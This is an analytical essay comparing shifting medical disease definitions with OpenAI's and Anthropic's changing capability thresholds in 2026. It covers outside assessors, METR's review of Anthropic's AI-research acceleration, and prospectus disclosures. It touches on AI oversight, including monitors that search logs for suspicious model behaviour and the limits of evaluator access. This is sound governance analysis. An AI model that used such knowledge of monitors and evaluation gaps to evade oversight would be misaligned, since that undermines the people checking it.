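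OpenAI also changed the meaning of "High". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing High ones with suitable protections. That is accurate, but the 2023 limit applied to a model's score after safeguards, so OpenAI could release a model that scored High before safeguards and Medium after them. Since 2025, High has described the model's capability, regardless of safeguards. Releasing a model that was still High after safeguards would have broken the old rule, but releasing a High model can comply with the new one. A growing number of released High models therefore does not show that OpenAI has become more reckless.

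### What "no model has crossed" means

On 31 August 2026, no OpenAI model had been declared Critical, although OpenAI had been treating Astra as over the threshold since 7 August. To interpret a claim that no model has been declared Critical, a reader needs to know its date, the risk area and whether it counts provisional findings.

The reader also needs to know which version of the definition was used. In 2023, one route to Critical in cybersecurity required a model to build working attacks on unknown flaws "across all software projects". The current wording requires this only for "many" hardened systems. Astra failed most of the challenges in Irregular's tests, so it did not meet that route's old wording. It might still have counted as Critical under the other 2023 route, which covers new kinds of attack on hardened targets and has barely changed. The change from "all" to "many" made a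 crossing easier to declare, so it does not support the suspicion that companies only rewrite thresholds to avoid crossing them.

Persuasion and self-replication no longer have thresholds, so it is true by default that no model has crossed one, and this would be true even if a model had recently gained either ability.

Small numbers make all of this worse. In a survey of 9,623 people, reclassifying one person changes the result by about a hundredth of a percentage point, but if three of a company's 12 models meet the cutoff, reclassifying one more raises the share from 25% to 33%. The effect of moving the cutoff is also much harder to predict. Suppose five models score 47, 48, 49, 52 and 70 on a test with a cutoff of 50, so that two meet it. Lowering the cutoff to 47 would include all five, while raising it from 53 to 65 would make no difference. Models released within a few months of each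 other often have similar abilities, so a small revision can reclassify a whole generation or none of it.

But a small number of models is also easier to recheck. Muntner and colleagues could separate the effect of a new definition from a real change because they had each participant's blood pressure and could apply both guidelines to it. A developer that publishes scores as well as ratings lets outsiders do the same, at least until the test is saturated. It could also report results under both definitions for a while. If it has kept a copy of an old model, it can run a new test on it, whereas Feinstein and colleagues could not put a patient from 1955 through a modern scanner.

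## Who gains when a definition moves

The people who define diseases or AI risks often have a stake in the definition. When a committee lowers a diagnostic cutoff, drug companies gain customers and some healthy people become patients. When an AI developer drops an ability from its list of risks, it no longer has to guard against that ability. Researchers have found many financial ties among the experts who define diseases, but it is much harder to show that these ties influenced the definitions.

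### Experts with ties to drug companies

Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013), in *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, started from lists of costly diseases and top-selling drugs. For each common condition, they looked for the latest publication since 2000 in which an American expert panel had reconsidered the definition or how doctors diagnose it. They found 16 publications on 14 conditions, including hypertension, asthma, depression and Alzheimer's disease. All six authors agreed that ten would widen a definition and one would narrow it. The effect of the other five was unclear.

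The panels widened definitions in several ways. In 2003 the hypertension panel created "pre-hypertension", a label for people just below the cutoff. The depression panel removed an exclusion for people who had recently lost someone close. The multiple sclerosis panel allowed doctors to diagnose the disease from a single scan. Some panels had good reasons, such as evidence that people previously considered normal were at higher risk. But no panel rigorously assessed the harm its changes might do, and only six of the 15 mentioned possible harms.

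On the 14 panels that published disclosures, an average of 75% of members had ties to drug or device companies, and the typical member with ties was linked to seven companies. People with ties led 12 of the panels. Most of the companies with ties to the most panel members also had a product at stake. Bristol-Myers Squibb, Merck and Novartis, which all sold blood pressure drugs, each had ties to eight of the 11 people who created the category of pre-hypertension.

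Moynihan and colleagues warn that their data can't show that the companies bought wider definitions, because they had no comparison group. A test would have to compare panels that had many company ties with panels that had few, ideally on the same question, and only one of the 14 panels reported no relevant ties. Among the others, there is no clear relationship between the share of members with ties and whether the panel widened the definition. About half of the rheumatoid arthritis panel had ties, one of the lower shares, and it widened the definition. The only panel that narrowed a definition was the one for anemia in kidney disease, where 15 of 17 members had ties, 13 of them to Amgen, which sells an anemia drug.

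Companies may also hire specialists who favored early treatment before they were paid. More sensitive tests lead to definitions that include milder disease, no matter who is on the panel. A wider definition can also be a better one. *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* notes that people who learn early that they have hypertension can change their habits or start drugs. But these explanations don't show that the panels were unbiased. If three quarters of the experts share an interest, there may be nobody on the panel who wants to argue against a wider definition, which could be why the panels paid so little attention to harm.

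Disclosure hasn't solved the problem. Lisa Cosgrove and Sheldon Krimsky (2012) studied the panels behind DSM-5, the manual that American psychiatrists use to define mental disorders. The American Psychiatric Association required panel members to disclose their ties to industry and limited most of their income from it to $10,000 a year while they served. Cosgrove and Krimsky found that 69% of the task force in charge still had ties. The figure for the previous edition was 57%, but the comparison is rough because that edition had no disclosure rule and researchers had to reconstruct the ties from other records.

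In 2009 and 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, recommended that guideline panels generally exclude people with conflicts of interest, and that chairs have none. Moynihan and colleagues found that on panels publishing in 2012, 76% of members had industry ties, compared with 74% before. This isn't quite a fair test, since some of the 2012 panels had started work years earlier.

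### The AIDS definition of 1993

In the early 1990s, people with HIV and their lawyers pressed the American government to widen the definition of AIDS. They had an obvious stake in the outcome, and they were largely right.

Under the 1987 definition from the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), a person with HIV had AIDS after developing one of 23 listed conditions. The CDC had based the list mostly on illnesses that doctors saw in the first patients, many of them gay men. The activist group ACT UP used the slogan "Women don't get AIDS, they just die from it" because women with HIV often developed other conditions, such as severe pelvic infections and cervical cancer, and some died without ever meeting the definition.

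The CDC had written its definition of AIDS to count cases, but the Social Security Administration also used it to award disability benefits. Someone with an AIDS diagnosis usually qualified quickly, while someone just as sick with an unlisted illness had to prove they could not work. In 1990 the New York lawyer Terry McGovern sued on behalf of people the agency had turned down, and activists protested at federal offices. Cities had a stake too, because federal money for AIDS care depended partly on how many cases they reported.

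In 1991 the CDC proposed that anyone with HIV and fewer than 200 CD4 cells per microliter of blood be counted as having AIDS, even without any of the illnesses listed in the definition. CD4 cells are white blood cells that help coordinate the immune system. HIV destroys them, and a healthy adult has roughly 500 to 1,500 per microliter. Activists objected that many women and poor people never got a CD4 test, and they wanted more illnesses on the list. The final definition, which took effect on 1 January 1993, included the CD4 criterion and added invasive cervical cancer, tuberculosis of the lungs and recurrent pneumonia.

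Reported AIDS cases among adults and adolescents more than doubled, from about 49,100 in 1992 to 103,500 in 1993, according to the CDC's *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*. About 55,400 of the 1993 cases qualified only under the new criteria. The other 48,100 or so met the old criteria, slightly fewer than the year before, so the epidemic itself had not doubled. In 1994, after health departments had reported much of the backlog, the count fell to around 80,000.

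Reported cases rose by about 150% among women and 105% among men, so the change did reach the people activists were speaking for. But roughly nine in ten of the new cases qualified through a low CD4 count alone, the criterion activists had considered inadequate, and less than 1% qualified through cervical cancer.

The criterion also made medical sense. Doctors were already using a count of 200 to decide when to start drugs against a deadly form of pneumonia, so the cutoff identified people who could benefit from treatment. But the change caused a break in the statistics. To continue the earlier trend, the CDC estimated when the newly included patients would have developed one of the old listed illnesses.

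The activists' financial interest was a reason to check their argument. It could be checked, and women with HIV were in fact dying of illnesses that weren't on the list. Still, the unfairness came mainly from the benefits rule, which the government could have fixed without changing how it counted AIDS. In 1993 Social Security did write separate HIV rules that covered conditions affecting women.

### Who wants an AI model over the line

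An AI developer mostly loses by declaring that a model has crossed a capability threshold. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Even a High rating can lead to legal trouble, as when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's law over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Pauker and Kassirer's formula can show how much these costs might distort a decision. In the earlier example, which counted everyone's losses, safeguards costing 1 prevented harm of 21, so the threshold was about 5%. Suppose the developer pays the full cost of the safeguards but would bear only a tenth of the harm, because most of the victims would be strangers who could never collect damages. If it cares only about its own losses, its threshold rises to 1/2.1, or 48%. If it would bear less than a twenty-first of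 the harm, it would lose more by adding the safeguards than by leaving them out, even if it were certain that the model was dangerous. Legal liability lowers the threshold by making the developer pay for more of the harm.

Publicity also lowers the threshold, because customers take a crossing as a sign that a model is unusually strong. If that publicity is worth 0.5 to the developer, the net cost of declaring a crossing is halved and the threshold falls to 24%. If it is worth more than the safeguards cost, the developer gains by declaring every model over the line. The same company can therefore be tempted to declare a crossing too early where safeguards are cheap and to explain one away later where they are expensive. Many people at these companies also care about harm that no court would make them pay for, so these figures describe the companies' incentives more than their likely decisions.

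Other parties also have reasons to prefer one finding or the other.

| Party | Reasons to want a crossing declared | Reasons to want none declared |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Publicity, and evidence for rules that would bind its rivals | Cost, delay and legal duties |
| Rivals | Restrictions on a competitor's product | Fear of new rules for the whole industry |
| Investors | A sign that the product is ahead | Lost sales and a lower share price |
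| Governments | Grounds for oversight, and early warning of new weapons | Economic growth and a lead over other countries |
| Safety groups and outside testers | Attention, funding and support for regulation | Fear of losing access to the developer |

These interests can overlap. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, reported that OpenAI, ahead of its planned stock market listing, had hired Dean Ball, the architect of President Trump's AI Action Plan, to lead a new policy team. There is no sign that the hire affected a threshold, but it shows how easily people move between writing government policy and working for a company with a stake in it.

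Findings about AI can also become political quickly. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work led some people in the field to call for new regulation. They might be right, as the AIDS activists were, but someone who wants regulation has a reason to read an ambiguous result as proof that a threshold has been crossed.

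The developer's stake matters most because everyone else depends on the developer for evidence. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written their rivals' behavior into their policies, though in different ways.

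Under OpenAI's framework, the company may lower its own requirements in a risk area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

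The public acknowledgment is valuable because it gives outsiders a date and a reason to examine. The other conditions are weaker than they look. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and a careless rival's stop 40%. OpenAI could drop to 50% and still be more protective than the rival. The more dangerous the rival's model already is, the easier it is to argue that weakening OpenAI's safeguards adds little risk. If every careful developer had this clause, they could all lower their safeguards nearly to the level of the least careful one.

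Competitors also come up, less conspicuously, when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient. One factor it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments", and the framework doesn't require a public announcement each time this factor influences a decision. Neither provision changes a model's rating, however.

Anthropic's clauses mostly become stricter when rivals are careful or far behind. The main clauses apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those above the AI research threshold.

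| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

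These commitments don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is probably when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the table doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise to. Its reason is that pausing could give the lead to a less careful developer, and every developer in the race can cite that reason.

The first two commitments apply only once a model has crossed the AI research threshold or soon will, which also gives Anthropic a reason not to declare that one has. Anthropic itself decides whether this condition is met, and it also judges what its competitors have. It admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

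Anthropic makes it harder to use rivals as an excuse in its Risk Reports. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can't approve the report without the agreement of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

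### Outside assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication.

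OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names the first four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will study how models behave during training and internal use, and how well OpenAI's tests and monitors catch bad behavior. This could reveal a lot about OpenAI's safeguards, but as OpenAI describes the work, the company will still decide whether its own models have reached the High or Critical threshold.

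The terms of embedded evaluations vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI does not pay Transluce and covers only its computing, equipment and workspace. But OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for conflicts of interest as well as security, so it helps decide who is independent enough to assess it. For its Risk Reports, Anthropic leaves that approval to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also rules out reviewers whose success depends entirely on work from AI companies, and people with close personal relationships at Anthropic.

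OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually restricts people from moving directly between an assessor and the company it assesses, which reduces the incentive to write a lenient report in the hope of a job. It may not help much when a whole organization has the conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, repeats a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Such work may still make the models safer, but it is a weaker check on the company.

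OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research may explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal.

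Transluce controls its own report but can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is the most serious restriction for thresholds, because the Critical threshold applies during development, before a model is public. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce will also publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed, so readers will at least know what it wasn't allowed to examine.

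If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could easily discourage employees from reporting problems. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat. She thinks such conversations matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots among its reasons for using outside testers.

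OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Mowshowitz is glad the program exists and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he doesn't think it fulfills Altman's promise, and both judgments seem fair.

### How far the medical comparison holds

Most medical panel experts who had industry ties were tied to companies that gain when a disease definition widens. An AI developer judging its own model often gains when the definition of a dangerous capability narrows. If self-interest alone shaped these definitions, disease definitions would tend to widen and capability thresholds would tend to rise or disappear.

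The medical record fits this pattern, with ten definitions widened and one narrowed, though better tests and new evidence could explain much of that. The AI record is mixed. OpenAI removed persuasion and self-replication from its rated categories, which was in its interest. But it also made Critical in cybersecurity easier to reach by one route, and then declared that Astra had crossed the threshold, although this meant costly safeguards. There are too few cases to establish a trend in either direction.

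The conflict of interest is also more direct in AI. A doctor on the hypertension panel might have received speaking fees from Merck, but Merck did not write the definition. The panel also set a rule for millions of patients its members would never meet, while a developer usually knows which of its models a new definition would affect. So even if industry ties had little effect on medical panels, that would not be very reassuring about AI companies.

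Medicine's usual remedy for overdiagnosis is to give a panel inclined to widen a disease's definition a member who asks whether the new patients will benefit. This doesn't transfer well to AI, because a developer inclined to clear its model needs someone whose job is to argue that the model has crossed the threshold. Where safeguards are cheap and publicity is valuable, the developer also needs a skeptic who challenges claims that the model has crossed it.

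The evidence on disclosure does apply to AI, because it doesn't depend on whether the people setting a definition gain by widening or narrowing it. Psychiatrists disclosed their ties, but most of the task force still had them. It is public knowledge that OpenAI sells the models it rates, but that doesn't make its ratings any more independent.

Moynihan and colleagues found no panel that had rigorously examined the harm a wider disease definition might do. The same neglect occurs with AI thresholds, except that the overlooked harm comes from narrowing the definition. A developer that raises or removes a threshold should have to estimate what could happen if a model with the ability had no safeguards. Safety groups that want a lower threshold should likewise estimate how many honest users it would block.

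Judges without conflicts of interest will be harder to find in AI than in medicine. Moynihan and colleagues point to the consensus program of the National Institutes of Health as a model for panels free of industry ties. That program convened the panel that declined in 2013 to adopt lower cutoffs for gestational diabetes. One case doesn't prove that independence led to this decision, but it shows that medicine can assemble such a panel. In AI, many of the people who understand the strongest models work for the companies that build them, and outside testers depend on those companies for access.

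Conflict-of-interest rules also tend to cover the wrong people. Anthropic's ban on financial interests covers outside reviewers, who only comment, but not the executives who make the final decision. The Institute of Medicine, by contrast, wanted the person in charge of a panel to be free of conflicts.

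## A disputed crossing: Anthropic's AI research threshold in 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic judged that it was below its AI research threshold. On 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic might have crossed it by July. On 9 November, Anthropic published a finding that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, and the next day it told prospective investors that the company had. Any policy built on thresholds assumes that a developer can tell when it has crossed one, or at least when the matter is in doubt. This is hard with the AI research threshold because part of it depends on how fast a whole company is progressing, which no test of a single model can measure.

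### Five wordings in under two years

Anthropic's original policy had no such threshold. The company added one in October 2024 and has reworded it four times since.

| Version | Date | What counts as a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A model can fully automate an entry-level remote researcher's work, or dramatically speed up AI progress |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate thresholds with their own safeguards |
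| 3.0 | February 2026 | AI squeezes two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Reworded to reflect what Anthropic had meant |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI can replace Anthropic's whole research staff, or progress doubles and AI plausibly explains much of the gain |

In its changelog, Anthropic describes the April edit as mostly a clarification, with "some substantive changes". The July edit addressed a question that had come up in discussion, which was whether the threshold would be met if AI progress were steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic decided that it would not, because other factors might go on canceling out the help from AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an ever faster pace, but concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

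### What doubled progress means

Under the July definition, Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is staff replacement. Its models would have to be able to substitute fully for all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

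- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the baseline rate.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The baseline is the rate of progress without significant help from AI. Anthropic has to compare the current rate with both the rate it would expect without that help and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models.

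AI progress compounds, so doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. A company whose rate of progress had doubled would make two years' gain in one, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Anthropic warns that this is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it is much harder. If computing power only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, or three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In Cotra's simple model, labor and experiments matter equally, so tripling research output without extra computing power takes nine times as much labor. She allows for a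 range of roughly four to nine times, then raises her guess to about ten because faster researchers also use up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to her guess, though people are not very good at estimating their own speed-up.

Much of the early evidence was about productivity. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that AI coding tools had more than doubled each Anthropic researcher's effective output, but others at METR disputed this. Even if Kwa is right, a little more than double is far below what Cotra thinks the threshold requires.

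### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

For its February Risk Report, Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected that the sample was small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it. Based on evidence from outside the report, METR still agreed that the risk was very low. But it asked for more leading indicators, which are measures that move before a change shows up in finished models.

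The August Risk Report, which covered models up to 15 July, used leading indicators. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused a speed-up in 2025, but thought AI had become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. It kept its risk rating at "low", though, according to ai.rud.is, with less conviction than before, partly because the best task-based tests had become saturated.

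Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. Even so, Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

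METR is right about that, because "less than 2" describes both 1.97 and 1.2, and a reader would draw very different conclusions from those two numbers. Anthropic had written down its doubt but gave the public only the more reassuring part of its assessment.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. These findings are compatible because METR regards the threshold as an early warning. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed it by 15 July.

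### METR's eleven weeks of access

The review was part of a larger investigation. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. The data included training results, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

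*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. That range is very wide. If capabilities grew ninefold in a normal year, as in Anthropic's example, they would grow 17-fold at 1.3 times the normal rate and 729-fold at 3 times. The estimate also applies to well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks can score, while the policy refers to capabilities overall. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

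METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes the forecasts for future models, the analysis of possible bottlenecks and METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. The main measure METR could publish was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

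Anthropic's reason for withholding evidence is serious, since publishing methods for faster AI research could undermine safety. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Full publication might not have settled the argument, because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and left researchers at both organizations uncertain. But outsiders can't check the most important step, the inference from the data to the cause. Mowshowitz would like Congress to obtain the full report.

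### Three filings and a system card

Anthropic filed a prospectus while preparing to sell shares to the public, and revised it twice within 15 days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the wording of the filings. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. On 2 November, it added that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterward, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

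On 10 November, Anthropic reported that it had met the threshold. It based this finding on its overall pace and on "what we expect from future models", not on the performance of current ones. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as over the threshold. The company didn't specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. It wrote that it was still assessing the data and would publish more. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

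A prospectus is a strange place to announce that a safety threshold has been met, but legal risk may explain it. Investors can sue a company whose prospectus leaves out a material risk, so lawyers tend to insist on disclosure. The disclosure can also attract buyers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as presenting recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan. Investors who accept that plan would see a crossing as good news.

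In its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. It did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepts the card's finding on novel biological weapons but accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers about the AI research threshold, because METR had just estimated an acceleration of about 1.9. Zinner thinks the card and the filing can both be true, because the card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the expected course of the company's research.

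| Source | Published | What it assesses | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public August Risk Report | 14 August | Models up to 15 July | Acceleration below 2 |
| METR's review | 5 November | The same models | Plausibly crossed, though most researchers lean against |
| METR's wider assessment | 5 November | Anthropic's pace up to October | About 2, range 1.3 to 3 |
| Mythos 5.2 system card | 9 November | One model | Not met, but uncertain |
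| Third filing | 10 November | Future models and overall pace | Met |

Zinner is right about the logic, but the contradiction exposes a flaw in the threshold. A single model may be able to replace a research staff, but it can't have a rate of progress. Yet Anthropic's policy attaches some duties, such as the mandatory outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports, to individual models. If the company has met the threshold but none of its current models has, it isn't clear whether the review is required. The pledge to delay development when Anthropic has a clear lead is better drafted, because it also covers models the company will develop "imminently".

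Meeting the threshold doesn't always oblige Anthropic to slow down. Its plan calls for ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development, AI systems that search those logs for suspicious behavior by people or models, and systematic tests of its models' alignment. The pause on general releases that Anthropic announced on 30 November went further than any of these measures.

### Why the evidence arrives late

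Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", measures that show a change only after it has happened. If a company's rate of progress doubles on 1 January and staff track the average rate over the previous 12 months, that average will be only 1.25 times the old rate at the end of March. It will reach 1.5 times at the end of June and 2 times at the end of December, a year after the change. The real delay may be longer, because a finished model reflects research from months before.

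Such a lag would also make estimates rise as newer models entered the data. Mowshowitz reports that the estimate rose from about 1.7 in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models to about 1.9 once METR added recent internal models. Anyone who saw only released models was further behind. In the spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was still too early to tell.

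Leading indicators arrive sooner but are harder to interpret. A developer can measure code output every day but has to guess how much of it leads to better models. Direct tests of research ability don't solve this, because the strongest models are outgrowing them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded on 20 November that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. So the phrase "observes or expects" in the definition is sensible, because a developer that waited for a reliable trend could find that AI had been driving its research for a year.

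### Which rate counts as normal

An acceleration of 2 means progress at twice some earlier rate, and people disagree about which earlier rate to use. Suppose an index of AI capability rose 12 points a year through 2024, 16 points in 2025 and 31 points in 2026. The 2026 rate is 2.6 times the rate before 2025, but only 1.9 times the 2025 rate. If AI had little to do with the 2025 speed-up, that year belongs in the baseline and the company is just short of the threshold. If AI caused a good part of that speed-up, the baseline should be the rate before 2025, and the company is well past the threshold.

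Anthropic's confidence that other factors drove the 2025 speed-up is therefore important, because it supports using the baseline that is harder to double. METR's comparison period also includes most of 2025. The 2018–2024 baseline in version 3.0 would exclude that year.

It also matters whether progress sped up or jumped once. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of short LessWrong posts, suggests that METR's graph fits a substantial jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. In round numbers, suppose the index had been rising 15 points a year and then rose 29 in a year, about 1.9 times the old rate. If 5 of those points came from a single move to a larger model, the remaining 24 are 1.6 times the old rate.

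A jump from a larger model might not happen again, and Anthropic's definition distinguishes between gains from computing power and gains from AI research. Mowshowitz accepts that a single jump could explain the released models alone, but argues that the unreleased ones rule that explanation out. dprkay agrees that a jump can't explain everything. The remaining disagreement is between 1.6 and 1.9, a seemingly small difference that would make Anthropic's July position much less of a close call.

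### An estimate just below the cutoff

Nobody can measure the acceleration of a research program to two decimal places. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is a rough guide to the uncertainty around 1.97, although it is for a later period. If we treat it as a 95% range, with the true figure as likely to be a given percentage above the estimate as below it, an estimate of 1.97 implies a 47% chance that the true acceleration is above 2. An estimate of 2.03 implies a 53% chance. The evidence is practically the same in both cases, but under a rule based only on the estimate, just the second would count as a crossing.

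Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. If its best guess was really 1.8, the chance of a crossing falls to about 31%, which still leaves a lot of doubt about whether the threshold was crossed. That doubt also helps explain METR's position, because someone who puts the chance at 40% can lean against a crossing and still call it plausible.

Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July depends on how uncertainty is treated. If a crossing requires the whole range to be above 2, Anthropic was far from one, and METR's October figures wouldn't establish one either. If the central estimate decides, Anthropic was just under the threshold. If it is enough for any part of the range to reach 2, Anthropic had crossed. Version 3.4 does not choose among these rules. It refers only to what Anthropic observes or expects, and requires only that AI's share of the credit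 be plausible.

Anthropic should probably have given itself provisional status in August. By Pauker and Kassirer's formula, a 31% chance of a crossing justifies acting if the benefit in a real crossing is more than about 2.2 times the harm of a false alarm. Better logs and alignment tests probably meet that condition easily, since they would be useful even without a crossing. By declaring provisional status, Anthropic would also have told the public what it had told its own staff, that it might already have crossed the threshold.

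### Late, revised or early

If Anthropic had met the definition by 15 July, its announcement on 10 November came almost four months late. The company's admission that it had missed an earlier acceleration makes a late announcement more plausible, though the filing doesn't identify which acceleration it missed. The best evidence against it is the judgment of most of the researchers who saw the private data. Cotra's view that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold doesn't contradict theirs, because she was judging METR's figures for the year to October. She works at METR but had no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report. Her reading is a reasonable best guess, but a range that starts at 1.3 can't confirm it.

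The case for retrospective misclassification is weaker. Anthropic never declared a crossing and then withdrew it, and its public wording in August understated a doubt but did not reverse a finding. The timing of the July edit is uncomfortable, because it took effect only a week before the date the August report covers. But the edit excluded the case in which overall progress is steady or slowing, and METR found that progress had sped up, so the edit probably did not change the result.

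The earlier rewrites deserve more suspicion. Under the 2024 wording, a model that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work would have been enough to cross the threshold. By July 2026, crossing it required either a model that could replace the entire research staff or a doubling of progress. A model could easily pass the old test and fall far short of the new one, and this may be true of Anthropic's late-2026 models. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing an assessment of Mythos 5.2 against the 2024 wording.

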